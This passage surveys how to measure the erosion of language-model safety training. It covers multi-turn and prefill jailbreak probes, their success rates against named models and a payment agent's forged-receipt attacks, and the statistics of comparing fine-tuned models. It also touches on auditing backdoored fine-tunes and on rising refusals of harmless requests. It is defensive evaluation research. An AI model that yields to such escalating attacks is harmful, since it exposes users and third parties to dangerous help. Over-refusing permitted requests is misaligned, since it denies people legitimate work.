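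However, the human attacks differed from the automated ones in who wrote them and how long they took, as well as in how many turns they used, and Li and colleagues urge caution in comparing the two. On HarmBench, 91.6% of the successful human attacks used more than one turn, but the testers could use as many turns as they liked, so this doesn't show that they needed more than one.

Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) better isolated the effect of format in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*. They built attacks that a tester could send either as one message or over several turns, with equivalent content. Success rates differed between the two forms, and defending against one didn't guarantee protection against the other.

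### Single-turn and multi-turn tests of the same models

Most later comparisons found more failures over several turns, though the design of some gave multi-turn attacks an advantage. *MultiBreak* (2026) used an automated method to write single-turn attacks with the same harmful aims as its multi-turn conversations, and found that the conversations succeeded more often. But the benchmark groups its conversations by how many turns a successful attack had needed, which suggests that the conversations had already succeeded before the comparison, while the single-turn attacks were new.

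A large multi-turn advantage can also come from a single technique. *APort Vault* (2026) replayed attacks on AI agents that make payments, once as single messages and once as conversations. Across the six categories it lists for the middle difficulty levels, the agents made 10 forbidden transfers in about 36,600 single-turn attempts and 130 in about 34,900 multi-turn attempts, nearly 14 times the rate. But 112 of the 130 came from one category, forged receipts. Without that category, there were 18 multi-turn transfers and nine single-turn ones, so the multi-turn rate was only about twice as high. Testers should therefore report results for each technique as well as the total.

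The first reply is also an imperfect guide to the rest of the conversation. In *Useless but Safe?* (2026), users clarified what they wanted in later turns, and conversations ended with similar harmfulness scores whether or not the model had started with a firm refusal. The paper calls the strength of the first refusal a poor proxy for the safety of a conversation. Yet safety in the first turn did predict safety in the whole conversation in the paper's statistical model. Both results could hold if the first turn gives some information about safety, but too little to replace a longer test.

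The *ADVERSA* pilot found little sign of gradual weakening in recent commercial models. Owiredu-Ashley tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 on five harmful requests, running one conversation of up to ten rounds with each model on each request. Four of the 15 conversations ended in a harmful reply, three of them in the first round. The fourth came in round two, when the model complied with a reworded version of the request it had just refused. With only 15 conversations, the true failure rate could be between about 8% and 55%. A single-turn test with the same wording would probably have caught the three first-round failures.

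### Several turns or several tries

Unequal numbers of tries can mislead here just as they can in a prefill probe, because each extra turn gives the model another opportunity to fail. With ten independent tries and a 5% chance of a harmful reply on each, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

Liu and colleagues prove that safety can decline at exactly this rate in a memoryless system, where earlier messages don't affect later replies. Such a model would fail in 40% of ten-turn conversations even though its chance of failing on each turn stayed the same.

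In some published comparisons, multi-turn attacks get more tries than single-turn attacks, which is a serious problem. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports success rates of 35% with a single turn and 86% over five turns, and attributes the increase to gradual steering and to defences that erode over time. But five independent tries at 35% each would succeed at least once 88% of the time, so the extra tries could account for the whole difference.

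Tries at the same request are not independent, so an average success rate of 5% per try doesn't necessarily mean that ten tries will succeed for 40% of requests. If half the requests have a 10% chance of success on each try and the other half have none, the average is 5%, but ten tries at each request would succeed for only 33% of requests. A tester therefore can't calculate the right control from a single-turn rate and has to run it.

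A good control uses the same requests, judge and total number of model replies in three conditions:

- The tester sends the original request repeatedly, each time in a new conversation. This measures the effect of luck, and only works if the model's sampling is random enough for its answers to vary.
- An adaptive tester rewords the request after seeing each reply, but sends every new wording in a new conversation. The improvement over plain repetition measures the value of searching for a better wording.
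- The same adaptive tester keeps everything in one conversation. Any further improvement comes from the history.

In the bookshop example, ten separate conversations about the culprit would give the assistant as many chances to fail as one ten-turn conversation. Only a higher failure rate in the ten-turn conversation would show that the earlier turns had made the assistant easier to persuade.

Huang and colleagues came close to comparing the last two conditions. They trained one tester to write a single message and another to write two turns, then measured how often each made a model produce harmful sentences from AdvBench.

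| Model tested | One-turn tester | Two-turn tester |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 0.3, 7B | 65.2% | 66.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 59.5% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 74.3% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3, 14B | 96.0% | 30.1% |
| Qwen3, 32B | 89.1% | 28.3% |

The extra turn made the tester much less successful against four of the five models. The researchers suggest that a second turn makes it harder for the tester to learn which of its messages worked. Their tester was also a small model that tended to stop playing the user after two turns. The result therefore shows that a skillfully written single message can work better than a poorly conducted conversation, but not that conversation history is harmless. On the scripted task described earlier, where a user disputes a correct answer, the two-turn tester did better against three of the five models.

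More direct evidence comes from Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*. They took conversations in which an attack had succeeded and replayed only the last few of the attacker's messages in a new conversation, with new replies from the model. For each conversation, they looked for

the smallest k for which score(last k messages) ≥ original score − ε

where ε is a small allowance for error. They call this k the effective horizon, and divide it by the number of messages in the original conversation to get a ratio.

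In successful two-turn conversations, the average ratio was 0.73 with one attack method and 0.68 with another. Each of these conversations has a ratio of either 0.5, which means the last message was enough on its own, or 1. The averages therefore imply that the last message was enough in about 54% and 64% of cases, so many apparent multi-turn failures were single-turn failures that took the attacker two turns to find.

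In 111 successful five-turn attacks, the average ratio was 0.51, or about 2.6 messages, so at least 39% of these attacks must have needed more than the last message. Luck could affect individual cases, because the model may comply or refuse by chance in any replay, and trying several lengths gives a short one more chances to succeed. The test also had no control that repeated plain requests. Even so, the result supports the view that earlier turns often serve mainly to find the right message, but that the model's replies also seem to depend on them in a good share of cases.

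Zhang and colleagues found further signs that search matters. When they ran the Crescendo message generator repeatedly from the same general strategy, it eventually did about as well as a method that planned a different strategy for each run, because random variation alone produced enough different conversations.

A company deciding whether to release a model has to worry about any of these effects, because a persistent attacker can also try many times. The right remedy depends on the cause. Limiting repeated attempts may help if the cause is the number of tries, but a model that concedes more because of what it has already said needs different training.

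### Weakening in long conversations

Salmani and Lewis measured how often replies were safe at each point in long conversations. A second copy of the tested model played a user who kept pursuing the same harmful goal, and the conversation continued even after an unsafe reply. They used two requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. In a short experiment, they followed every branch of a conversation up to the sixth reply. In a long one, they followed 2,500 conversations up to the 51st reply for each model and request.

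| Model and request | Safe, first reply | Safe, sixth reply | Safe, 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

These rates are for single replies, so they aren't inflated by counting a failure anywhere in the conversation. Repeated tries could still produce a similar decline in safe replies if a model that gives in once keeps giving in. Gemma's medical result fits this explanation very well. If the model had a constant 15% chance of first giving in at each reply and never recovered, 0.85^6 ≈ 38% of sixth replies would be safe.

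The same explanation works less well where every first reply was safe. In the short experiment, each first-reply rate comes from only 20 replies, so a rate of 100% for one model and request is weak evidence. But four of the six combinations of model and request had no unsafe first replies, for a total of 80 safe replies. To reach their later rates without recovery, these four would have needed a 9% to 16% chance of giving in at each reply, so about ten of the 80 first replies should have been unsafe. Something about the later turns evidently made failure more likely.

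The model's own concessions, the user's persistence or better wording could have made the replies less safe. According to the automatic judge, Llama Guard, the simulated user's messages became less harmful on average while the replies became less safe, which suggests that more openly harmful messages were not the cause. But as Salmani and Lewis point out, a mild follow-up can still pursue a harmful goal. The study used two requests and one judge, so it shows that such a decline can happen, but not how common it is.

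A long conversation history doesn't always help the attacker. In the *ADVERSA* conversations that never produced a harmful reply, the models settled into firmer refusals by rounds six to ten. Wei and colleagues extended unsuccessful five-turn attacks by another five turns. With one attack method, continuing the full conversation raised the success rate by 8.8 percentage points on average across six models. Continuing from the conversation's most promising point, and keeping only the messages needed to reach it, raised the rate by 17.4 points. Finding the shorter version took extra replays, which gave it some advantage, but the result fits the idea that earlier refusals make another refusal more likely, just as earlier concessions can lead to more.

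The same experiments include current commercial models. After the first five turns, the method had succeeded on 13.8% of requests with GPT-5.6 Luna and 46.5% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. A different method succeeded on 8.2% and 26.4%. Gemini 3.8 Flash was more vulnerable to both methods, but the first method's success rate against it was about 1.8 times the second's.

Developers' own figures, such as Anthropic's multi-turn results for its Claude models, are hard to compare for the same reason. A reader comparing them with another developer's results would need to know how many turns each test used, what its rule for retries was, and who or what did the testing and judging.

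### Is this the same weakness as shallow safety training?

Prefill probes and multi-turn probes both work because earlier compliant text influences what a model writes next. In a prefill probe, this text is the start of the current answer, while in a multi-turn probe it is in earlier replies. The model in a multi-turn probe starts a new answer each turn, so it could still open with a refusal, but in most failures it doesn't.

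Ma and colleagues argue that the two weaknesses have the same cause. They say an attacker steers the conversation until a compliant opening is the natural way to begin a reply, and shallow safety training has little effect after the opening. Training models to state a decision before replying, based only on whether that decision was right, raised the average share of safe replies across five sets of multi-turn conversations from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. Training the same models to imitate safe replies to the same conversations brought the shares to 75.9% and 59.9%.

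This is good evidence that an early decision is a useful place to intervene, but it doesn't establish why the original models failed. The training also taught the models which conversations were harmful, so they may have become better at recognising harm. They also became more cautious in general. On one test, Llama's refusals of harmless requests rose from 10.0% to 20.4%, and Qwen's rose from 7.2% to 26.4%. The Llama model still gave safe replies only 58.5% of the time on the conversations that Li and colleagues' human testers had written.

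Other evidence suggests that a model in a multi-turn attack may stop representing the exchange as harmful. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) found that by the end of Crescendo conversations, models' internal activations for a harmful reply were closer to those for harmless text than to those for harmful text. The activations were clearly different when the model received only the final message. A defence that interrupts harmful activation patterns also failed against Crescendo, which makes sense if those patterns are no longer present.

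In prefilled answers, by contrast, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues could still detect the harm from the models' activations after thousands of tokens. The two studies used different models and methods, so the contrast is only suggestive. If it holds, training a model to recover from harmful openings may do little against gradual escalation, because the model has to recognise that the conversation has become harmful before it can recover.

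A tester could check this by running an after-refusal probe on the reply in which a model complied. If the model completes the refusal, the failure depended on how that reply began. The tester could also run the same multi-turn probe on a model before and after recovery training, and compare the improvement with the improvement on a prefill probe.

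## Telling eroded safety training from training that was shallow to begin with

The three probes can show that a model fails once it is past its first refusal, but not whether it used to do better. Suppose the bookshop assistant names the culprit in 55% of prefilled answers. If last month's version did so in 56%, the model was already shallow, but if the earlier figure was 3%, the assistant has lost most of its training at that depth.

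The 56% and the 3% are close to the real rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat as released and for the version that Qi, Panda and colleagues had deepened, with 20 harmful tokens in place. A suspect model that scores 55% could be an intact copy of the first or a badly eroded copy of the second. The evidence of erosion is the difference from the reference model:

D(d) = H_suspect(d) − H_reference(d)

where H(d) is the harmful-response rate with d tokens of the opening in place. The same subtraction works for after-refusal and multi-turn probes. Both models need the same requests, openings, system instructions, sampling settings, waiting time and judge, because a change in any of these can move the rate by more than mild erosion does.

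### Leave room for the rate to move

A difference can only appear if the reference model's rate has room to change. The intact Llama-3-8B-Instruct already gave harmful answers 87% of the time after a supplied agreement, so even a complete loss of safety training could add at most 13 percentage points. A first-turn refusal test can also hide a change, because a model may become much more inclined to comply and still refuse nearly everything.

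Zhang, Estornell and colleagues give an example of a test too strong to be useful for this purpose. Their prefill probe clearly separated the released version of Google's Gemma-2-9b-it from the recovery-trained version. But AutoDAN, an automated attack that rewrites the request, succeeded on 92% of 50 requests with the released model and 94% with the recovery-trained one, a difference of one request. A tester using only AutoDAN would have concluded that the two models were equally safe.

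Standard sample-size arithmetic shows how much the starting rate matters. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from rate p1 to rate p2 at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs about

n = 7.85 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

requests. Suppose that fine-tuning doubles the odds of a harmful answer, whatever they were before.

| Reference model's rate | Rate after the odds double | Requests needed per model |
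|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | about 2,400 |
| 10% | 18.2% | about 280 |
| 50% | 66.7% | about 130 |
| 90% | 94.7% | about 490 |
| 99% | 99.5% | about 4,700 |

Real erosion may not change the odds by the same factor at every depth, so the table is only a guide to choosing depths. For any reference rate between about 10% and 80%, the number of requests needed stays below 300, which a standard request set can supply.

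The tester can find suitable depths by first running the reference model alone. Five harmful tokens are enough for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which then fails a little under half the time. Five hundred tokens would suit the recovery-trained Gemma model, which refuses about half the time at that depth, but not the released version, which almost never refuses. If even short request-specific openings make the reference model fail nearly 100% of the time, a generic agreement to help may leave more room for the failure rate to rise.

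A tester should choose the depths before testing the suspect model, because someone who looks at eight depths and reports the largest gap will sometimes report one that arose by chance. With eight independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 34%. Results at neighbouring depths are not independent, so the true figure is lower, but naming one depth in advance as the main comparison and treating the others as supporting detail is still sensible.

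### A worked example: harmless data and 330 requests

Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-1.1-7B-IT on three harmless datasets: SAMSum (summaries of chats), SQL Create Context (database queries) and GSM8K (school mathematics). They measured the share of the 330 HEx-PHI requests that got a harmful response on the first turn. Before fine-tuning, this was 1.5% for Llama and 1.8% for Gemma.

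The standard error of the gap between two rates, if each comes from its own random sample of n requests, is

√{[p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / n}

A gap of about two standard errors or more is unlikely to be chance.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama, after | Gap | Gap in standard errors | Gemma, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSum | 23.4% | 21.9 points | 9.0 | 2.0% |
| SQL Create Context | 15.4% | 13.9 points | 6.6 | 2.8% |
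| GSM8K | 3.3% | 1.8 points | 1.5 | 2.9% |

The first two Llama results are plain evidence of erosion, but the mathematics result is not. Its 95% margin runs from about −0.5 to +4.1 points, which is consistent with no change or with a rise to about 5.6%, nearly four times the original rate. A tester would need about 1,130 requests per model to detect a true gap of the observed size with 80% power. Every Gemma gap is smaller than one standard error, so the same data that clearly damaged Llama had no detectable effect on Gemma. A tester can't assume that a dataset is safe for one model because it was safe for another.

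The paper reports Llama's rates as 1.5 ± 0.2 before fine-tuning on mathematics and 3.3 ± 0.4 after, where the ± is the spread over three runs on the same 330 requests. The separation between these figures suggests that the fine-tuned model reliably gives about six more harmful answers on this set. But a developer usually wants to know whether another 330 requests of the same kind would show the same gap, and the ± doesn't measure that.

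A deeper probe might settle the question with far fewer requests. Going from 1.5% to 3.3% multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by about 2.2. If the same factor applied at a depth where the reference model fails half the time, the rate there would rise from 50% to 69%, and about 100 requests per model would be enough. Whether the factor applies at that depth would have to be tested, but the test would be small.

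### Pair the results by request

The calculation above treats the two models' answers as unrelated samples. In practice both models answer the same requests, and a tester who saves the result for each one can do better. Requests on which both models refuse, or both give harmful answers, contain no information about a difference. Only the requests on which the two models disagree matter. If fine-tuning had no effect, about half of these should have gone each way. (Statisticians call this McNemar's test.)

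In the mathematics example, the original model gave about five harmful answers and the fine-tuned one about eleven. The averages don't show which requests these were, and it makes a large difference:

- If the fine-tuned model still failed on all five of the original requests and added six more, the models disagree on six requests, all in the same direction. The chance of this without a real effect is about 3%.
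- If it failed on eleven entirely different requests, the models disagree on sixteen, eleven one way and five the other. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 21% of the time.

Pairing can also reduce the number of requests needed for 80% power. That number is about 440 if the models' failures overlap completely, but stays at about 1,130 if they overlap no more than chance would predict. Models that share most of their parameters probably fail on many of the same requests, so the number should usually fall between these two. A tester should check the overlap before counting on a smaller sample.

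Random sampling also makes answers differ, even between two runs of the same model. Running the reference model twice shows how many differences to expect. If its two runs differ on ten requests, and the reference and suspect models differ on twelve, most of the apparent changes are noise. Sampling several answers per request, with the same number for both models, reduces this noise but doesn't replace testing a larger set of requests.

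### Measure how likely a refusal is

A harmful-response rate records only whether each answer was harmful. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the probability of a refusal's first token from 99% to 60% and raises that of a compliant answer's first token to 40%. With randomness turned off, the model picks the more probable token and still refuses every time, so the rate stays at zero even though the model has moved most of the way towards complying.

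A tester with access to token probabilities can measure this movement directly. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, use what they call the refusal loss, which is the negative log-likelihood of one fixed refusal sentence. Averaged over the sentence's n tokens, it is

L(x) = −(1/n) × Σ log P(r_t | x, r_1, …, r_{t−1})

where x is the request and r_1 to r_n are the tokens of the refusal. A higher loss means that the model finds the refusal less likely. In the example, the first token's contribution rises from 0.01 to 0.51. For a prefill probe, the tester inserts the harmful opening between x and the refusal, and subtracts the reference model's loss from the suspect's for each request. The result is a paired difference that can show movement even when both models refuse everything or neither refuses at all.

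Wang, Hu and colleagues call the measure a proxy, and it has limits. A model that has switched from one polite refusal to another will have a higher loss on the first without being any less safe. This is a serious concern because fine-tuning often changes a model's style, though scoring several common refusals helps. The measure also can't show what the model would write after refusing, so the model trained to refuse and then answer anyway would probably score well. Values are hard to compare between model families that split text into tokens differently.

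*When Safety Routing Breaks* uses a related measure that deals with part of the wording problem. At the first position of the answer, it takes the model's highest score for any token on a list of refusal openings and subtracts the highest score for any token on a list of compliant ones. A positive margin favours refusal. The paper tracks these scores layer by layer in a safety-trained model before and after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. After fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher, so the margin never became positive. Copying the safety-trained model's final-layer activations into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the lost margin, so the fine-tuned model had evidently kept much of what it needed to refuse. Because the margin is measured only at the first position, a tester would have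 to repeat the measurement after harmful openings of different lengths.

Another option is to measure how far the parameters have moved. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a copy of a model on harmful answers and recorded the direction its parameters moved. They then tracked how far ordinary fine-tuning moved the original model in that direction. When they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples from the Dolly dataset, movement in that direction rose from 0 to 6 early in training, while a continuous safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. Later the movement slowed, but the score fell below 1.

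A tester would most like to catch the early stage. But the safety score was still fairly high then, so the model may have already lost something or may only have come closer to the point at which it would. A depth curve at that stage would help to distinguish the two. *Safety Direction Adapter* gives a reason not to rely on internal measures alone. It compared the internal direction associated with refusal in public fine-tuned models with the direction in their originals, and found that the change in direction was only weakly related to how much less safe the models had become. One coding model's safety score was 13.5 points lower even though its direction was almost unchanged.

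### What studies of partial loss have found

Most evidence on erosion comes from first-turn refusal tests, and the results depend heavily on how the fine-tuning was done. *When Safety Routing Breaks* reports HEx-PHI rates for three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: the released model, one trained on 256 further safety examples, and one trained on 10,000. The researchers fine-tuned each version on general instructions from Alpaca, once by adjusting all the parameters and once with LoRA, a common method that trains a small number of added parameters.

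| Version | Before | 100 examples, all parameters | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, all parameters | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 44.8% |
| With 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 74.8% | 58.8% |
| With 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 67.6% | 31.2% |

The second and third versions both started at 0%, so a first-turn refusal test would have ranked them equal. The second then lost more safety in every condition, and each time it ended up less safe than the released model, although it had started out safer. Because of this floor effect, the starting scores did not indicate how much fine-tuning the safety training could withstand.

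The LoRA figures help to explain why other researchers have found that fine-tuning on harmless data does little damage to safety. Wang, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples, and its average harm score on AdvBench went from 1.01 to 1.00 on a scale from 1 to 5. The studies used different request sets and training settings, so the fine-tuning method may not be the only reason their results differ. Neither study's results should replace a test of the actual model.

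Prefill probes suggest that the deeper part of safety training can be lost sooner than the opening refusal. Zhang and colleagues' recovery-trained Gemma model was also fine-tuned with LoRA at a low learning rate, yet its refusal rate at a prefill depth of 100 tokens collapsed after only 50 steps on Alpaca. The researchers attribute such losses to a conflict between instruction data, which trains the model to continue smoothly, and recovery training, which trains it to break off mid-answer. If they are right, almost any ordinary fine-tuning would weaken recovery, even when it doesn't threaten the opening refusal. The prefill probe would then be the more sensitive test for deepened models. It may not detect any erosion at that depth in ordinary shallow models, because their refusal rate there is already near zero.

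After 1,000 steps of the same harmless training, the Gemma model's internal activations still carried enough information for the classifier to catch more than 99% of harmful answers at 100 tokens.

None of these studies reports both first-turn and deeper probes on a series of checkpoints saved as one model's safety training gradually eroded. Zhang and colleagues retested their models with prefills at several points during fine-tuning, but their discussion gives no first-turn rates for those points. *When Safety Routing Breaks* pairs first-turn results with something like an after-refusal probe for two models. After 100 harmless examples, supplying the start of a refusal cut the harmful-response rate from 85.7% to 34.9% for the version with 256 safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% for the one with 10,000. The 256-example version had therefore also lost more of its ability to finish a refusal,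 which the first-turn rates alone would not have shown. Kazdan's group also tested the same models both on the first turn and with supplied openings, but each model had undergone a different kind of fine-tuning rather than a different amount.

It is therefore still unknown how early each probe would detect a gradual loss of safety training. A simple way to find out would be to fine-tune one model with shallow safety training and one with deepened safety training on harmless data, save checkpoints every few steps, and run all the probes on each checkpoint with the same requests and number of tries. The budget would be modest for a 7-billion-parameter model.

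### Lost ability and changed style

Fine-tuning can change the harmful-response rate through effects unrelated to safety training. A model that has become too incompetent to help with a crime will score as safer, and a judge can wrongly rate incoherent answers as harmful or harmless.

The Llama model in the table above shows how hard it can be to separate lost safety training from lost ability. Adjusting all its parameters on 5,000 examples lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 68.6% to 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its harmful-response rate was then 71.2%, slightly below the 75.4% it had reached after 100 examples. That small drop could reflect chance or lost ability, and is not evidence that safety recovered. The LoRA version is easier to interpret. After 5,000 examples, its MMLU score was still 65.3%, but its harmful-response rate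 had risen from 6.2% to 44.8%, so most of what it had lost was safety training.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured accuracy, coherence and safety together, using 1,840 requests from four sources. Two of their fine-tuning tasks called for very short answers, a single letter for science questions and true or false for reading questions. Before fine-tuning, Llama Guard rated 27.0% of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's responses harmful. In the most accurate checkpoints, the rate was 48.7% after the science task and 5.2% after the reading task. The 48.7% includes meaningless single letters that Llama Guard rated unsafe, so a loss of capability looked like a loss of safety. The 5.2% could reflect one-word answers, which give little help with a harmful request. It may also have other causes, because the same model's rate fell to 8.5% after fine-tuning on school mathematics, which leaves it free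 to write at length.

The two common ways of scoring answers can disagree even when the answers are coherent. The researchers fine-tuned four models on Alpaca and scored them both for harmful content and for compliance, which means fulfilling the request instead of refusing. Compliance scores were generally higher than harm scores, because models often gave safe answers that weren't refusals. Between the first and fifth passes through the data, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's harm score fell while its compliance rate rose overall, so only the harm score suggested that the model had become safer.

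Testing with more requests reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't resolve conflicting results between request sets. Training the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics raised its overall harm rate from 5.1% to 6.9%. That is the same 1.8-point gap as in the worked example, but with 1,840 requests it amounts to about 2.3 standard errors. Yet this model looked safer than the original on one request set and less safe on another, a difference that the overall rate hides.

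A model can also seem safer because it refuses more of everything. *Safety Direction Adapter* compared public fine-tuned models with their originals on harmful requests, cyber misuse, refusals of harmless requests and general ability. One fine-tuned version of Qwen3-1.7B scored 18.5 points better than the original on harmful requests but refused 29.7 percentage points more of the harmless ones.

It therefore helps to sort every answer into a refusal, a harmful answer or something else, and to run a small set of harmless requests and a test of ability at the same time. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also recommend always reporting perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a separate language model finds the text, because high values can point to incoherent answers. Some combinations are easier to explain than others:

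| Change from the reference model | Most likely explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| More harmful answers, fewer refusals, ability about the same | Eroded safety training | Whether the gap is larger than chance |
| Fewer harmful answers, fewer refusals, ability much worse | Lost ability to help | A sample of the answers |
| Fewer harmful answers, more refusals of harmless requests too | General over-refusal | The rate on harmless requests |
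| More harmful answers, refusals about the same | Judge errors, or harm after a refusal | The full text of the disputed answers |

### When there is no reference model

For a public fine-tuned model, the best substitute is usually the released model it was made from. *Safety Direction Adapter* used this approach, although the full training history was not known for every model it tested. The approach works only if the evaluator identifies the right starting model. Developers often release both a base model and an instruction-tuned one, and comparing a model fine-tuned from the base with the instruction-tuned version can make it seem to have lost safety training it never had.

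The choice affects that study's averages. Its eight Llama models scored an average of 4.9 points worse on safety than the instruction-tuned original, but one of the eight was the base model, which scored 17.5 points worse. Without it, the average loss is about 3.1 points. The remaining seven include a model deliberately altered to stop refusing, so even this figure doesn't describe ordinary fine-tuning.

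A developer's old test records can also serve as a baseline if they include the requests, openings, settings and raw answers. The developer can then run the same test on the current model and have one judge score both sets of answers. An old summary rate is much less useful, because the judge may have changed since. Customers who depend on a hosted model should collect such a record now, because the provider may later withdraw the current version.

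Quick recovery doesn't establish that a model's original safety training was still partly there, because refusing could simply be easy to learn. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, models damaged by training on 100 harmless examples returned to a 0% harmful-response rate after ten safety examples, and those damaged by 5,000 did so after 50. This fits the idea that some of the original training remained, but the comparison didn't include a model that had never had safety training. Base models also become much safer once something makes them open with a refusal.

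If there is no usable reference, the tester can report how the model behaves at each depth and how its rates compare with those of similar models. That is enough for a buyer to decide whether to deploy it, since 55% is a bad result whatever the model's history. But the tester can't conclude from these results that the safety training has eroded, or tell the developer whether to undo a recent change or deepen the original training.

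## What the added probes let a test battery detect and what they miss

A test battery combines a first-turn refusal test with one or more of the three probes. A probe is worth adding if it lets the battery catch damaged models it would otherwise have passed, without causing many more false alarms. To check this, a tester has to run the battery on models whose condition is already known.

### Build models of known condition

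The set should include intact models, harmlessly fine-tuned models, and models damaged to several degrees. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) built such a series from two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each training set had 6,000 medical questions with answers. In one version all the answers were correct, and in the others between 1% and 100% were subtly harmful. The questions and the amount of training stayed the same, so any difference between the versions came from the harmful answers and not from fine-tuning itself.

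A test battery for refusals should be tried on models damaged in different ways as well as to different degrees. Some of Kazdan and colleagues' models, for example, had lost the opening refusal, while others had lost the ability to stop after refusing. The set should also include starting models with shallow safety training and ones whose safety training has been deepened. Many of these models will be dangerous, so a tester should guard them as closely as a collection of harmful answers.

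For the intact models, the tester can run the reference model several times. Kaplan had every model answer every question twice and compared the two sets of answers, which could differ only by chance. Across 40 combinations of model and settings, the comparison wrongly showed a significant change in two cases for one group of questions, one for another and none for harmful requests. At the 5% level, chance alone would produce about two per group. The unmodified model's results also varied by up to about 3 points between servers, so all the models in a comparison should run on the same server.

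Harmlessly fine-tuned models are the hardest to label. In Kaplan's experiments, training on correct medical advice alone lowered refusals of harmful requests by 19 percentage points for Llama and by 31 for Qwen with its reasoning switched off. These comparisons were unplanned and used only 35 requests, but the results agree with earlier evidence that harmless data can do substantial damage to safety training. Because "harmless" describes only the training data, a tester should label these models by their measured condition, using many more requests than the battery uses. Otherwise, a battery that correctly detects erosion will seem to raise more false alarms than one that misses it.

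Thirty-five requests are too few for most purposes. Kaplan calculated that the smallest change they would detect 80% of the time was between 11 and 23 points, depending on the comparison. The detectable change shrinks with the square root of the number of requests, so 330 similar requests would detect changes of about 4 to 8 points. A better judge would have helped much less. In the main comparisons on another group of questions, judging errors caused only 2% to 16% of the variation, and most of the rest came from the models' own randomness.

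Testing only a few models also leaves the detection rate uncertain. If a battery caught all eight damaged models in a set, its true detection rate for other damaged models could still be as low as 63%, at 95% confidence. Testing the same eight models 20 times each would show how consistent the battery is, but it wouldn't narrow this range much.

### The cost of adding tests

Suppose each test wrongly flags 5% of intact models. If a battery has four independent tests and any of them can raise an alarm, the share of intact models it flags is

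1 − 0.95^4 ≈ 18.5%

A company that checks 1,000 intact models would have to investigate about 185 of them instead of 50. Real probes share requests and judges, so their errors will probably overlap and the true number will be somewhat lower than 185.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% among the tests, giving each 1.25%. This makes every test less sensitive. If the first-turn refusal test would catch a given loss 80% of the time at the 5% level, it catches the same loss only 62% of the time at 1.25%. To get back to 80%, it needs about 42% more requests. The added probes have to catch enough other damage to make up for the lost sensitivity.

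The two batteries in a comparison must have the same overall false-alarm rate. Suppose the first-turn refusal test catches half the damaged models, and the tester adds three useless tests that each raise an alarm at random 5% of the time. The battery will catch 57%, but the extra 7 percentage points are false alarms that happened to fall on damaged models.

A tester can also measure the whole battery's false-alarm rate directly by running it on intact models. Even if no run produces a false alarm, it takes 59 independent runs to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%.

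Repeated checks cause the same problem, because a company that tests a model after every update will eventually get a false alarm. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by treating the evidence as winnings from a series of bets. The test starts with a stake of 1 and, after each batch of prompts, multiplies it by a score that tends to be above 1 if the new model's behaviour differs from the old one's. If nothing has changed, the stake doesn't grow on average under any betting strategy, and the chance that it will ever reach 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore check after every batch, raise an alarm at 20, and keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5%. If each batch doubled the stake, the alarm would come after five batches.

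Richter and colleagues tried this on ten damaged checkpoints of each of three models. For Llama 3, the test detected even the least changed checkpoints in almost 80% of runs and flagged unchanged models less than 5% of the time. But it measured how toxic the models' text was, not whether they refused.

A battery could use the same method by splitting the starting stake among its tests and raising an alarm when their combined total reaches 20. The overall 5% limit on false alarms would hold even if the tests' errors were related. But each batch needs fresh requests, and a standard set of 330 would soon run out.

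### Detection with and without extra tools

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) compared sets of auditing tools on models of known origin. They fine-tuned OpenAI models in 13 ways, eight adversarial and five harmless. The adversarial ones included an obedient identity, the training that separates refusing from stopping, a hidden trigger and two kinds of encoding. Claude Sonnet 4 acted as the auditor and gave each fine-tuned model a risk score from 0 to 10. It audited each model 20 times with each set of tools, for 160 adversarial and 100 harmless audits per set.

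| Tools available to the auditor | Detected at 1% false alarms | Detected at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI benchmark only | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Questions to the models only | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training data only | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and questions | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Training data, questions and benchmark | 35.6% | 58.8% |
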